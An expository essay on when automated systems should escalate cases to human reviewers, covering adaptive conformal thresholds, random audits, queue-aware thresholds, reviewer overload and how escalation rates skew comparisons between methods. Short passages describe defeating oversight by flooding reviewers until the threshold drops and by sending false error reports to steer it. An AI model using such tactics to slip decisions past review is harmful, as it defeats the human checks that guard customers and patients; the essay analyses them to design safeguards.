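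Tracking an error target requires an update that responds to errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents one for prediction sets, which list all the plausible answers to a case instead of giving a single answer. Ordinary conformal prediction measures how badly each possible answer fits and leaves out any that fits worse than the correct answer did in, say, 90% of past cases. The set then contains the correct answer about 90% of the time, provided new cases resemble the past ones.

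The adaptive version keeps a working miss rate, α(t), which starts at the target α. For each case, the system

1. builds a prediction set using α(t);
2. observes the correct answer and records err(t), which is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise;
3. sets α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

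This keeps the long-run miss rate at the target for any sequence of cases, however much they change. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the working rate goes back up. If it rises above one, the set is empty and must miss, so it comes back down. Since the working rate can never go far below zero or above one, its rises and falls must nearly cancel over time, which happens only if about 10% of the sets miss. With these settings, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target after T cases is at most 181/T. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases but 18 points after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak at first.

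A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. A very small one behaves much like a fixed threshold. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much 12 stocks would fluctuate, and it did well on all of them. They highlighted four stocks where the fixed method had clearly failed, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

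*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. A system could make no errors for nine hours, get every case wrong in the tenth, and still meet a 10% target.

### One setting for both workload and accuracy

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses prediction sets to decide when to escalate. If the set contains a single answer, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system sends the case to the human expert who is best at telling those answers apart. The target miss rate α, set in advance, controls both the experts' workload and the combined system's accuracy.

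When α is close to zero, the sets are large, nearly every case goes to the experts, and accuracy approaches that of the best expert. In most versions of the method, raising α towards one shrinks the sets until the model decides every case. The best value lies in between. On photographs of skin lesions, one model alone was right 81.2% of the time and the best expert 80.6%. Together they reached 89.6%, with 39% of cases going to experts. The experts in this test were simulated, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

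A single setting is convenient, but a team can't use it to choose the workload and the accuracy separately. α is also easy to misread as the error rate of the automated decisions. A value of 5% means that the set misses the correct answer in at most 5% of all cases. If the system automates only a quarter of the cases, all of those misses could be among them, and the selective error rate could be as high as 20%.

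Raising α can even send more cases to experts. With one common way of scoring answers, raising it beyond a certain point produces many empty sets, and Bary and colleagues send those cases to an expert. An automatic rule that kept raising α to reduce the experts' workload would then increase it.

### Errors are visible only where someone checks

Gibbs and Candès assume the correct answer becomes known after every case. That is reasonable for stock prices, but an escalation system usually learns the answer only if a person reviews the case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that can pass questions to busy experts, assumes the system sees the correct answer only for the questions it passes on, and only after an expert has reviewed them. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an editor gives feedback only on selected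 interactions. The error rate can be controlled directly only among the selected interactions, not the skipped ones.

An error target applies to the decisions that nobody reviewed. In the example with 1,000 cases a day, the system would have been wrong on 30% of the cases it escalated, but it is wrong on 3% of those it automates. An update that used only the reviewed cases would estimate the error rate at 30% and keep raising the threshold, while one that counted every unreviewed decision as correct would keep lowering it.

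Auditing a random sample of the automated decisions solves this problem. If reviewers check 5% of the 900 automated decisions, or 45 a day, each error they find represents 20. On average they will find 1.35 errors a day, which gives the correct estimate of 27. A single day's estimate is too noisy to act on, but after 30 days the estimated error rate is usually within about half a percentage point of the truth. The audit adds 45 reviews a day to the 100 escalations. The sample must be random, because checking only suspicious decisions would bring back the original problem.

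Some answers also arrive late. A cardholder may take weeks to dispute a payment, and a team can follow only so many open cases at once. Wang and Simeone (2026) extend the adaptive method to this situation in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. When only the maximum delay is known, their best policy picks cases at random and, if there is room, follows each one for as long as its answer could take. It ignores the other cases and gives each answer it receives more weight to make up for them. Following every case briefly would be worse, because the team would never see the slow answers.

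The system needs to track relatively few cases at once. If answers can take up to 100 rounds and the system runs for 100,000, tracking every case could mean following 101 at a time. Wang and Simeone prove that the error rate approaches its target just as fast as if the system tracked every case, even when tracking capacity grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of total rounds to maximum delay. In this example that logarithm is about 7, although the proof leaves out a constant factor.

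### The case for keeping it fixed

A fixed threshold is easier to audit. If a customer asks why nobody reviewed a decision last March, the company needs only the score and the cut-off to answer. With an adaptive threshold, it also needs the context at the time and the history of updates, and it may have to explain why an identical case went to a reviewer the next day.

A single threshold is also easier for reviewers to understand. Blum and colleagues favour calibrating each machine separately, but they concede that a single threshold may be preferable in practice. Radiologists read images from several machines, and if the same score means different things on different machines, they may dismiss a suspicious image because its score looks low.

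Each additional threshold needs its own data. The GE cut-off in the Swiss study depended on 21 cancers. Moving it from 23 to 30 did not change the number of cancers caught, so the data gave little basis for choosing a value within that range.

Faulty feedback can move an adaptive threshold but not a fixed one. If auditors wrongly mark 2% of correct decisions as errors, a true error rate of 1% appears to be about 3%. An adaptive threshold with a 3% target would then settle at a true rate of 1%, using a good deal of reviewers' time to get there. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, calculated that with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, 100 false reports of errors could push a threshold up to 0.45 beyond its normal range. Anyone able to send false reports could use them to control the system.

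A bounded adaptive rule addresses some of these objections. It starts from a published default, moves only within a published range in response to listed signals, and records every change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used something close to this when they tested Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had set the threshold on data about eight years old. In the first weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

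The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. They couldn't yet know which women had cancer, so they based the new threshold on the recall rate, with two limits. The software's recall rate could be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of cases needing arbitration had to stay below 2.5 times the usual level. Afterwards the software recalled 6.7% of women at the first service, exactly 2 points above the human reader, but 10% at the second, still more than 5 points above the human reader there.

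Tracking a rate made sense here because the software still ranked images as well as it had on the older data, so the problem looked more like inflated scores than hidden errors. If the ranking had got worse, adjusting the recall rate would have concealed the decline.

Bounds on the threshold make certification easier because a regulator can test both ends of the range. On any set of cases, raising the threshold only moves decisions from the system to humans, so undetected errors are most numerous at the lowest permitted threshold and human workload is greatest at the highest. The selective error rate doesn't follow this pattern, because it can rise when the system hands over cases it would have got right. Bounds also limit the damage from false signals, and the record of changes lets an auditor reconstruct any decision. Bounds don't reduce the amount of data needed, since the team has to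 choose a range and a step size as well as a default.

Bounds also remove the long-run guarantee, which depends on the system being free to escalate every case. Suppose the threshold can move between 0.85 and 0.95, and the model develops the hidden errors in the table, getting only 85% of medium cases right while scoring them at 95%. The threshold rises to 0.95 and stops, so the medium cases still go through and the error rate stays at 6.3%. A bounded rule should therefore alert a person whenever it reaches a limit.

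## Should the threshold move when reviewers are busy?

A system should usually escalate fewer cases when its reviewers are busy, because each new case delays the ones behind it. If a rule sets the cost of every review at $5, it leaves out this delay, which is much longer in a busy hour than in a quiet one.

Suppose several reviewers work as one pool that clears 30 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), the average time from escalation to decision is 1/(30 − x) hours, where x is the number of escalations an hour. If x is 30 or more, the queue grows without limit.

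Most of the waiting that an extra case causes falls on other cases. The average number of cases in the system is x/(30 − x), and the slope of that formula, 30/(30 − x)², is the total waiting that one more case causes, including its own.

| Escalations per hour | Average time to decision | Undecided after 30 minutes | Total waiting caused by one more case | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 minutes | 8% | 1.2 hours | 0.888 |
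| 28 | 30 minutes | 37% | 7.5 hours | 0.825 |
| 29 | 1 hour | 61% | 30 hours | 0.600 |

The last column uses the same figures as the earlier examples ($100 per error, $5 per review and 95% reviewer accuracy) and adds a cost of $1 for every hour a case waits. A lower threshold also shortens the queue, so in practice the threshold and the queue length would affect each other until both stabilized.

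At 28 escalations an hour, if the cases were Pix transfers with the 30-minute daytime limit, more than a third would settle before an analyst had decided, even though the team appears to be coping.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare tasks that people do by hand with tasks that an AI drafts and people check. The manual tasks take an hour, with little variation. The AI-assisted tasks take 51 minutes of human time on average, but some errors slip past the check and need long repairs later. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual work and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted work. A team that knows only its average review time can therefore badly misjudge how long tasks will wait.

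The current backlog is a better guide to setting the threshold than the usual escalation rate for that time of day. If reviewers can handle 30 cases an hour and escalations jump to 50 for one hour, the backlog grows by 20. Even if escalations then drop back to 25 an hour, the reviewers need four more hours to catch up.

### A threshold that follows the queue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how a threshold should respond to a backlog. In their model, each case has a risk score s, and the system escalates cases that score above the threshold. The system's state consists of the queue length, n, and a reliability state, θ, which can worsen and recover at random. Automating a case has an expected cost c(s, θ), which is higher for riskier cases and in worse states. Each review has a cost g, and the queue adds a cost per minute that rises with n.

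Let V(n, θ) be the expected future cost of starting with n cases in the queue and making the best decisions from then on. Later costs count for slightly less. When a case arrives, the system can

- automate it, at a total cost of c(s, θ) + V(n, θ), or
- escalate it, at a total cost of g + V(n + 1, θ).

It should therefore escalate when

c(s, θ) ≥ g + [V(n + 1, θ) − V(n, θ)]

The bracket is the amount by which one more case in the queue raises future costs. It plays the same role as the price t under an escalation budget, but it changes with the backlog and the reliability of the model. In the paper's simulation, for example, automating a case with score s costs 50s² in the normal state, and a review costs 2. If the bracket is 6, the system escalates scores of 0.40 and above. If the queue lengthens and the bracket rises to 16, the system escalates only scores of 0.60 and above.

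Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows, because each extra case in the queue adds at least as much loss as the one before. One step of their proof assumes that the minimum of two convex functions is convex. That isn't true in general, but checking the possible cases one by one fixes the proof here.

When the model becomes less reliable, there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. In the simulation's bad state, automating a case costs 100s², so with a price of 6 the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.28 and more cases go to reviewers. But a bad spell also means that more cases worth reviewing are coming, which makes a place in the queue more valuable. If that raises the price from 6 to 14, the threshold stays at 0.40. If the price rises further, the best policy escalates fewer cases, even though automating them costs more than before.

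Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that the bad state raises the cost of automating at least as much as it raises the price of a place in the queue, for every score and every queue length. A team cannot check this without solving for V. The assumption is also stricter than it needs to be. At a score of zero, the bad state adds nothing to the cost of automating, so the assumption almost certainly fails in the paper's own simulation, yet the policy computed there still escalates more cases in the bad state.

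Their last result covers a company that forbids the system to automate cases above a certain risk, so that some cases must go to reviewers in each state. If these cases arrive faster, on average over time, than the reviewers can clear them, no policy can both respect the risk limit and keep the queue finite. If they arrive more slowly than that, escalating only the required cases does both.

Suppose the limit requires the team that clears 30 cases an hour to review 24 an hour normally and 60 in a bad spell. The queue stays finite as long as bad spells take up less than a sixth of the time, but it can still get very long. A two-hour bad spell adds 60 cases to the backlog, which then shrinks by only 6 an hour and takes ten hours to clear.

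The simulation is weak evidence. Ten cases arrive each minute, and five reviewers clear 1.2 each, for a total of 6, which the paper misstates as 7.5. The average cost was 26.05 for the optimal policy, 27.00 for a policy that responded to the queue but not to reliability, and 58.37 for a fixed threshold. Responding to reliability lowered the average cost by less than 4%, although it cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

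The 55% saving over the fixed threshold does not fairly measure the value of adapting. With that threshold, an average of 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so it must have escalated fewer than 3% of cases. If the costs are per minute, as their size suggests, automating everything would cost about 64 under the stated parameters. A fixed threshold of 0.30 would escalate about 42% of cases and cost about 23, which is less than the supposed optimum. Something in the simulation or its description must be wrong, so only the mathematics supports the rule.

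An earlier rule needs less information because it doesn't require a forecast of arrivals or staffing. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) send a post to a reviewer when the expected harm of leaving it to the AI, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the average loss, measured against an idealised benchmark, grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post matters, even when arrivals and staffing vary. With only AI or only humans, the loss grows at least in proportion to that time. Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, however busy they are.

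### When the surge is the danger

A threshold that rises when reviewers are busy removes protection during a surge, when more cases may be risky. For example, in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks an AI draft only if its risk of containing an error is above a threshold. When they made risky drafts more common, without changing the number of drafts, the best threshold rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. The reviewer would then check a draft with a 25% risk of error in ordinary conditions, but not in the riskier ones.

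This is sensible given the model's costs, because checking that draft would delay everything else. But errors in a surge may share a cause, such as a software update that makes the model misread one type of document. A hundred identical errors can do more than a hundred times the damage of one, so L, the cost of an error, may rise with the queue. In the table above, the full cost of an escalation, including delay, rises from $6.20 to $35. If L also rose from $100 to about $565, the threshold should not move.

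Someone may also fill the queue deliberately. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on AI agents that ask people for approval, lists flooding attacks on reviewers as an established problem. A fraudster could send a stream of odd-looking payments until the threshold dropped from 0.888 to 0.600, and then make a fraudulent payment that the system is 70% sure is legitimate, which would now skip review. Wang and Rachev's model leaves this out because its arrivals do not respond to the policy.

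Relaxing a formal guarantee can hide the loss of protection. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes raising the permitted miss rate of prediction sets when escalations exceed capacity. The guarantee then holds only for the higher rate, so a company that advertises a 5% miss rate would have to say how often it had switched to 10%.

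### What overload does to reviewers

Keeping the threshold fixed doesn't avoid the problem, because overloaded people start to apply their own. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes* covers about 70,000 emergency admissions at 15 Californian hospitals. When intensive care was more than 90% full, eligible patients were 9% less likely to get a place there. Nobody had decided to accept this effect. Removing it would save the hospitals an estimated 7.5 readmissions and 254 days of hospital care a year, which is modest for 15 hospitals.

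Alarm overload contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. After lightning disrupted the refinery, operators faced an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours, and several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. In the last 11 minutes before the vessel overfilled and caused the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with. The British safety regulator's case summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists faulty equipment and poor displays as causes. For alarms in general, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends setting alarm levels so that operators have time to respond.

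Hospital studies also find slower responses, though their explanations differ. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. In intensive care, the modelled response time to a potentially critical alarm was 2.8 minutes when the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the past two hours, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

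Some of that delay may be nurses' good judgement about which alarms could wait. In a later study at the same hospital, CHOP reports an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for alarms that needed action.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Their workload, measured by the number of patients they saw in a year, made no difference. Yearly totals are a poor measure of how busy a clinician was at a given moment, and ignoring a reminder isn't always a mistake. Still, a team with an overloaded queue should probably remove repeated escalations before it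 changes the threshold.

If overload also makes reviewers less accurate, escalating more can make the final decisions worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. For example, suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time with 100 cases a day and 85% of the time with 200. On its own, the system is right on 70% of the 100 most doubtful cases and 80% of the next 100. Reviewing only the first 100 prevents 25 errors. Reviewing all 200 is twice the work but prevents only 20 errors (15 in the first group and 5 in the second).

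Reviewers' speed also changes with workload. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that hospital staff worked faster as load increased. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that beyond a certain load, staff could no longer compensate and patients' stays lengthened. A queue model that assumes reviewers handle a constant 30 cases an hour is therefore likely to overstate delays at moderate loads and understate them at very high ones.

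### Keeping some protection in a surge

A company can list cases that always go to a reviewer, whatever the backlog. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, gives the example of purchase orders of €50,000 or more, which a manager must approve within ten minutes. If the reviewers in the earlier example drop everything else for such cases, and 10 arrive an hour, they would decide each one in 3 minutes on average, and about 4% would miss the deadline. At 25 an hour, 43% would. The list must therefore be short, and an attacker who knows what is on it can also flood reviewers with those cases.

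Cases that miss the deadline need a default. *SARC* requires the system to deny them, since allowing them would make escalation meaningless under load. Denial also avoids Wang and Rachev's capacity result, which applies to a system that can only automate or escalate. A system that can also hold or refuse cases can keep its safety limit, though some cases will be delayed or refused. HSE's list of causes for the Milford Haven accident includes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But denial is not always safe. It blocks legitimate payments, so an attacker could stop other people's business by flooding the reviewers with cases. It also prolongs the damage when the proposed action would repair a broken service.

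Another option is to reduce the number of cases that agents escalate. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an AI agent that escalates too much gets a narrower range of permitted actions, or its actions need a second approver. Narrowing the range should reduce the number of cases, but requiring a second approver adds work for a team that is already overloaded.

Even a few reserve staff can greatly shorten waits when reviewers are near capacity. At 29 escalations an hour, raising capacity from 30 to 36 an hour cuts the average time to a decision from an hour to under nine minutes. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* estimates that using flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals it studied up to $138 million over 23 months. Reserve staff have to know the work and arrive before the surge ends, so they can't help with a ten-minute attack.

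The simplest protection is to limit how far the threshold can move, as in the mammography trial. If it can never drop below 0.80, the fraudster's payment at 70% still goes to a reviewer. Without a limit, the escalation rate can fall sharply. The adaptive rule that Dai and colleagues tested for software repair escalated 27.8% of cases at half load and 2.8% at 80% load. Once the threshold reaches its limit, the queue starts to grow again, so a limit works only together with a default or extra staff.

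The right response also depends on why the queue has grown, which its length doesn't show. If there are more ordinary cases, escalating a smaller share is reasonable. If the model has got worse, the system should keep the threshold where it is or escalate more. If one account is producing most of the cases, the system should restrict that account. Random audits of automated decisions can reveal which of these has happened, so they should continue during a surge, even though they take time from an overloaded team. Lykouris and Weng similarly prioritize posts whose review would most improve later automated decisions. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so this learning takes up little of the reviewers' capacity.

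## Why does the amount of escalation distort comparisons between methods?

A method that sends more cases to reviewers usually leaves fewer errors, even if it picks those cases at random. When two methods escalate at different rates, their error counts therefore reflect both how well each chooses cases and how much human help each gets.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewers are always right. Method A escalates 500 cases at random. On average these include half of the errors, so reviewers catch 50 and 50 remain. Method B uses a score to choose 100 cases, which include 45 errors, so 55 remain. A leaves fewer errors than B, even though it chooses cases at random, because it escalates five times as many. If A had escalated only 100 cases, it would have left 90 errors on average.

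There are three common ways to turn these counts into a rate:

- selective error rate = wrong automated decisions / all automated decisions
- undetected error rate = wrong automated decisions / all cases
- system error rate = all wrong final decisions, the reviewers' included / all cases

For A, the selective error rate is 50/500, or 10%, and the undetected and system error rates are both 50/1,000, or 5%. For B, the selective error rate is 55/900, or 6.1%, and the other two are both 55/1,000, or 5.5%. The undetected and system error rates are equal here only because the reviewers make no mistakes. If the reviewers got 5% of their cases wrong, A's system error rate would be 7.5% and B's would be 6%.

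*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains that the selective error rate measures the risk of error in a case the system has already accepted, which is what a patient with an automated diagnosis wants to know. The undetected error rate instead measures the risk that any incoming case will end in an error nobody catches.

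B's selective error rate is 6.1% and A's is 10%, so comparing the methods on this rate seems to solve the problem. A escalates at random, which removes right and wrong decisions in proportion, so its selective error rate stays at 10% whether it escalates 100 cases or 500.

But now add method C, which uses a score to escalate 500 cases, catches 80 errors and leaves 20.

| | Escalated | Errors caught | Errors left | Selective error rate | Undetected and system error rates |
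|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| A, limited to 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 9% |
| A | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| B | 100 | 45 | 55 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| C | 500 | 80 | 20 | 4% | 2% |

C has a lower selective error rate than B, but it may be the same method with a different cut-off. Suppose C escalates B's 100 cases plus the next 400 on B's list, and those 400 contain 35 errors, or 8.75%. A random 400 of the original 1,000 cases would contain more errors, but 8.75% is still higher than the 6.1% error rate among all the cases B automates, so escalating the 400 lowers the selective error rate. Almost any score that ranks cases better than chance will look better if it is used to escalate more of them. The gain in accuracy after extra training in the *EmbodiSafety* tests is hard to interpret for the same reason.

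### How much comes from selection and how much from volume

We can roughly separate the effects of volume and selection by subtracting the errors that random escalation of the same number of cases would have caught. In this example, random escalation catches one error for every ten reviews, so all 50 of A's catches come from volume. B would have caught 10 by chance, so its selection adds 35. C would have caught 50 by chance, so its selection adds 30.

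This doesn't prove that B has the better score, because a method has less room to beat chance when it escalates more cases. With a perfect score, 100 reviews would catch all 100 errors, 90 more than chance. 500 reviews would still catch 100, only 50 more than chance. C therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain and B achieves 39%. The two adjustments rank the methods in opposite orders, and only a test at the same escalation rate can show which method chooses better.

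Comparing a method with random escalation can still show when its choice of which cases to escalate adds little. Two papers from late 2026 make this comparison. In both, the helper is a stronger AI model instead of a person, but the arithmetic is the same.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) used a cheap model to judge whether a document supported a claim. When the cheap model had low confidence, it passed the claim to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 187 times as much per claim. Together the two models reached 74.1% balanced accuracy, an average that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. GPT-6 Astra alone reached 73.8% at about three times the cost.

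Passing the same share of claims to the expensive model at random did as well as choosing them by the cheap model's confidence score, so the saving came from using the expensive model less often. With only 495 claims, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from choosing claims by confidence.

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) compares a learned rule for deferring questions with a much cruder one. Under the crude rule, Haiku, a small model, attempts every question, and a random share of those it leaves unanswered go to a GPT model. On 144 questions, the learned rule got 87 right. At the same cost, the crude rule would send 16% of the unanswered questions to the GPT model and get 86.1 right on average. If it sent 56%, it would get 88.9 right on average and cost about 4% more, still within the study's spending limit. Comparing the learned rule with the crude rule at 56% would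 make the crude rule look better only because it sent more questions to the GPT model.

### When asking counts against a method

Some scores have the opposite bias because they count only the cases the system decides correctly by itself. In the example, B decides 845 of the 1,000 cases correctly, C decides 480 and A decides 450. The model would get 900 right if it never escalated, so never escalating scores best, and C scores lower than B even though C leaves the fewest errors.

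Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that most tests of coding agents score only whether the finished work is correct. An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement therefore scores the same as one that asks about it.

Companies that advertise how much their systems do alone have a reason to leave human help out of the count. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it told investors that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023,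 they entered about 70%. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

How often self-driving cars get human help is mostly unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, describes letters he sent to seven companies in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars. These workers mostly give guidance or approval and don't steer, but without that number nobody can tell how much of a car's safety record depends on them. A company with fewer crashes might have better software or might ask for help more often.

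An accurate count of escalations still depends on which events it includes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a trial of a new version of a conversational assistant. Replies that sent users to a human at their request fell from 5.6% to 3.1% of turns, and replies that offered a human fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. But the share of users who reached a human barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Handoffs are the better measure of reviewers' workload, and counting replies instead would have suggested that the new version needed much less human help.

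### What the extremes reveal about a score

A simple way to test a score is to apply it to policies that nobody would want. A method that escalates every case has an undetected error rate of zero, and with perfect reviewers its system error rate is also zero. A method that automates only the ten easiest cases and gets them right has a selective error rate of zero, but it leaves reviewers with the other 990 cases.

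Trinh and colleagues designed their score, Ask-F1, to prevent the first of these. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of missing pieces of information that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that turn out to be useful. The harmonic mean stays low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five missing pieces by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

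If we apply the same formula to the 1,000 cases and count an escalation as useful when the model was wrong, B scores 45%, C 27% and A 17%, while escalating everything scores 18%. This order is sensible if reviews are fairly expensive. But never asking always scores zero, even when a review costs more than the errors it could prevent.

Methods can also be compared without thresholds, by how well they rank cases, but this can mislead when the underlying models differ. A common measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images and imagined a worse version that got 300 more wrong, all of them among its least confident answers. AUROC rose from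 93.7% to 98.1% because the additional errors were easy to spot, even though the worse version was no more accurate at any threshold.

### Criteria for a fair measure

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, set out four criteria for measuring a system that can reject cases, which here means escalating them. A measure should

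1. depend on the share of cases rejected;
2. rank two methods correctly when they reject the same share;
3. rank them correctly at different shares, if one outperforms the other;
4. give its highest value to a method that no other can outperform, and its lowest to one that every other method outperforms.

These criteria depend on what "outperforms" means. If the cost of a rejection is known, the cheaper method outperforms the other. If it isn't, Condessa and colleagues assume only that a rejection costs no more than an error and no less than nothing. One method then outperforms another in three cases:

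- both reject the same number, and it gets more of its automated decisions right;
- both leave the same number of errors, and it rejects fewer cases;
- both make the same number of correct automated decisions, and it rejects more cases, which means it leaves fewer errors.

A method that leaves fewer errors and also rejects fewer cases is better whatever the relative weight of errors and rejections. The separate mammography cut-offs described earlier met both conditions, flagging fewer images and catching two more cancers.

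Among A, B, C and no escalation, A and C are the only pair we can rank without knowing how much a review costs. C outperforms A because both escalate 500 cases and C leaves fewer errors.

Condessa and colleagues propose three measures that meet their criteria. Nonrejected accuracy is the share of automated decisions that are correct, or one minus the selective error rate. Classification quality is the share of all cases in which the method either automated a correct decision or escalated a wrong one. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to correct decisions among the escalated cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases.

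| | No escalation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrejected accuracy | 90% | 90% | 93.9% | 96% |
| Classification quality | 90% | 50% | 89% | 56% |
| Rejection quality | 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.7 |

Each measure puts a different method first. All three rank C above A, as the criteria require, but the criteria don't determine how to rank methods when neither outperforms the other.

Hendrickx and colleagues object to using either accuracy or rejection quality alone. Accuracy on the automated cases tends to favour the method that rejects most, because it keeps only its most confident predictions. Rejection quality tends to favour the method that rejects least, because it rejects only its least confident ones. If a method makes 100 errors and escalates a single case, which is one of those errors, its rejection quality is infinite even though 99 errors remain.

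Classification quality seems to avoid both problems, and *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), by the same three authors as the criteria, recommends it for comparing systems that reject different shares of cases. But it treats a needless escalation as just as bad as an undetected error. By Condessa and colleagues' formula, classification quality alone is enough to compare methods only if a rejection costs half as much as an error, for example $50 for a review and $100 for an error. With the $5 review from the earlier examples, relying on classification quality would wrongly lead to no escalation at all.

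### If the cost of asking is known

There is a good argument that matching escalation rates is unnecessary. If a team knows what a review and an error cost, it can add up the total for each method at whatever rate the method chose:

total cost = cost per error × errors left + cost per review × cases escalated

Condessa and colleagues call a known cost function the ideal measure. Forcing every method to escalate equally often could even be unfair, because choosing how often to ask is part of what a policy does. A comparison should give a policy credit for escalating when a review is worthwhile.

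This table shows the total for each method when an error costs $100.

| Cost of one review | No escalation | A | B | C | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,000 | $5,500 | $5,600 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| $5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $6,000 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| $10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,500 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,500 | $27,000 | $50,000 |

When each escalation costs $1, escalating everything is cheapest. C is cheapest at $5, B at $10, and no escalation at $50. A is never the cheapest, but at $1 it costs less than B, even though B scores higher on all three of the measures above.

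Total cost can show which method is better only if the same prices apply to every method and at every volume. That assumption is reasonable when a company buys reviews from an outside supplier at a fixed price and has good records of what its errors cost. It is less reasonable when the reviewers are a small team. Delay makes each further escalation more expensive as the team nears its capacity, so each of C's 500 reviews might cost much more than each of B's 100. If the team has time for only 100 reviews, it can't use C. If reviewers make mistakes, the total must include the cost of those too.

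People also disagree about the costs of reviews and errors. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of rejecting a case is hard to state when errors and rejections are measured in different units. In breast screening, for example, someone would have to say how many hours of a radiologist's time are worth one missed cancer. Different people may also bear the two costs. A payment company pays its analysts, but when it blocks a legitimate payment, the customer bears part of the cost. Researchers who publish a benchmark can't know what their readers pay for reviews, and a vendor whose product asks often has a reason to assume that reviews are cheap.

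A rough estimate of what a review costs is sometimes enough to choose between two methods. C catches 35 more errors than B and uses 400 more reviews, so the break-even price of a review is 35/400 of the cost of an error, or $8.75 if an error costs $100. Two managers who think a review costs $2 and $8 will both prefer C to B, but if their estimates are $5 and $15, they will disagree. Between A and B, the break-even price is only $1.25, because A catches five more errors with its 400 extra reviews. Condessa and colleagues derive the same kind of break-even price for any two methods, so a paper can report it without assuming what a review costs.

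Even when everyone agrees on the prices, total cost doesn't show why one method is cheaper. At $5 a review, C costs $1,500 less than B. If both use the same score, B's owner can save that $1,500 by changing the cut-off. But if B's score carries no information about the 900 cases it now automates, escalating another 400 of them would amount to choosing at random. That would leave about 31 errors and save only about $440, so B would need a better score to match C's cost.

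## How are methods compared at the same escalation rate?

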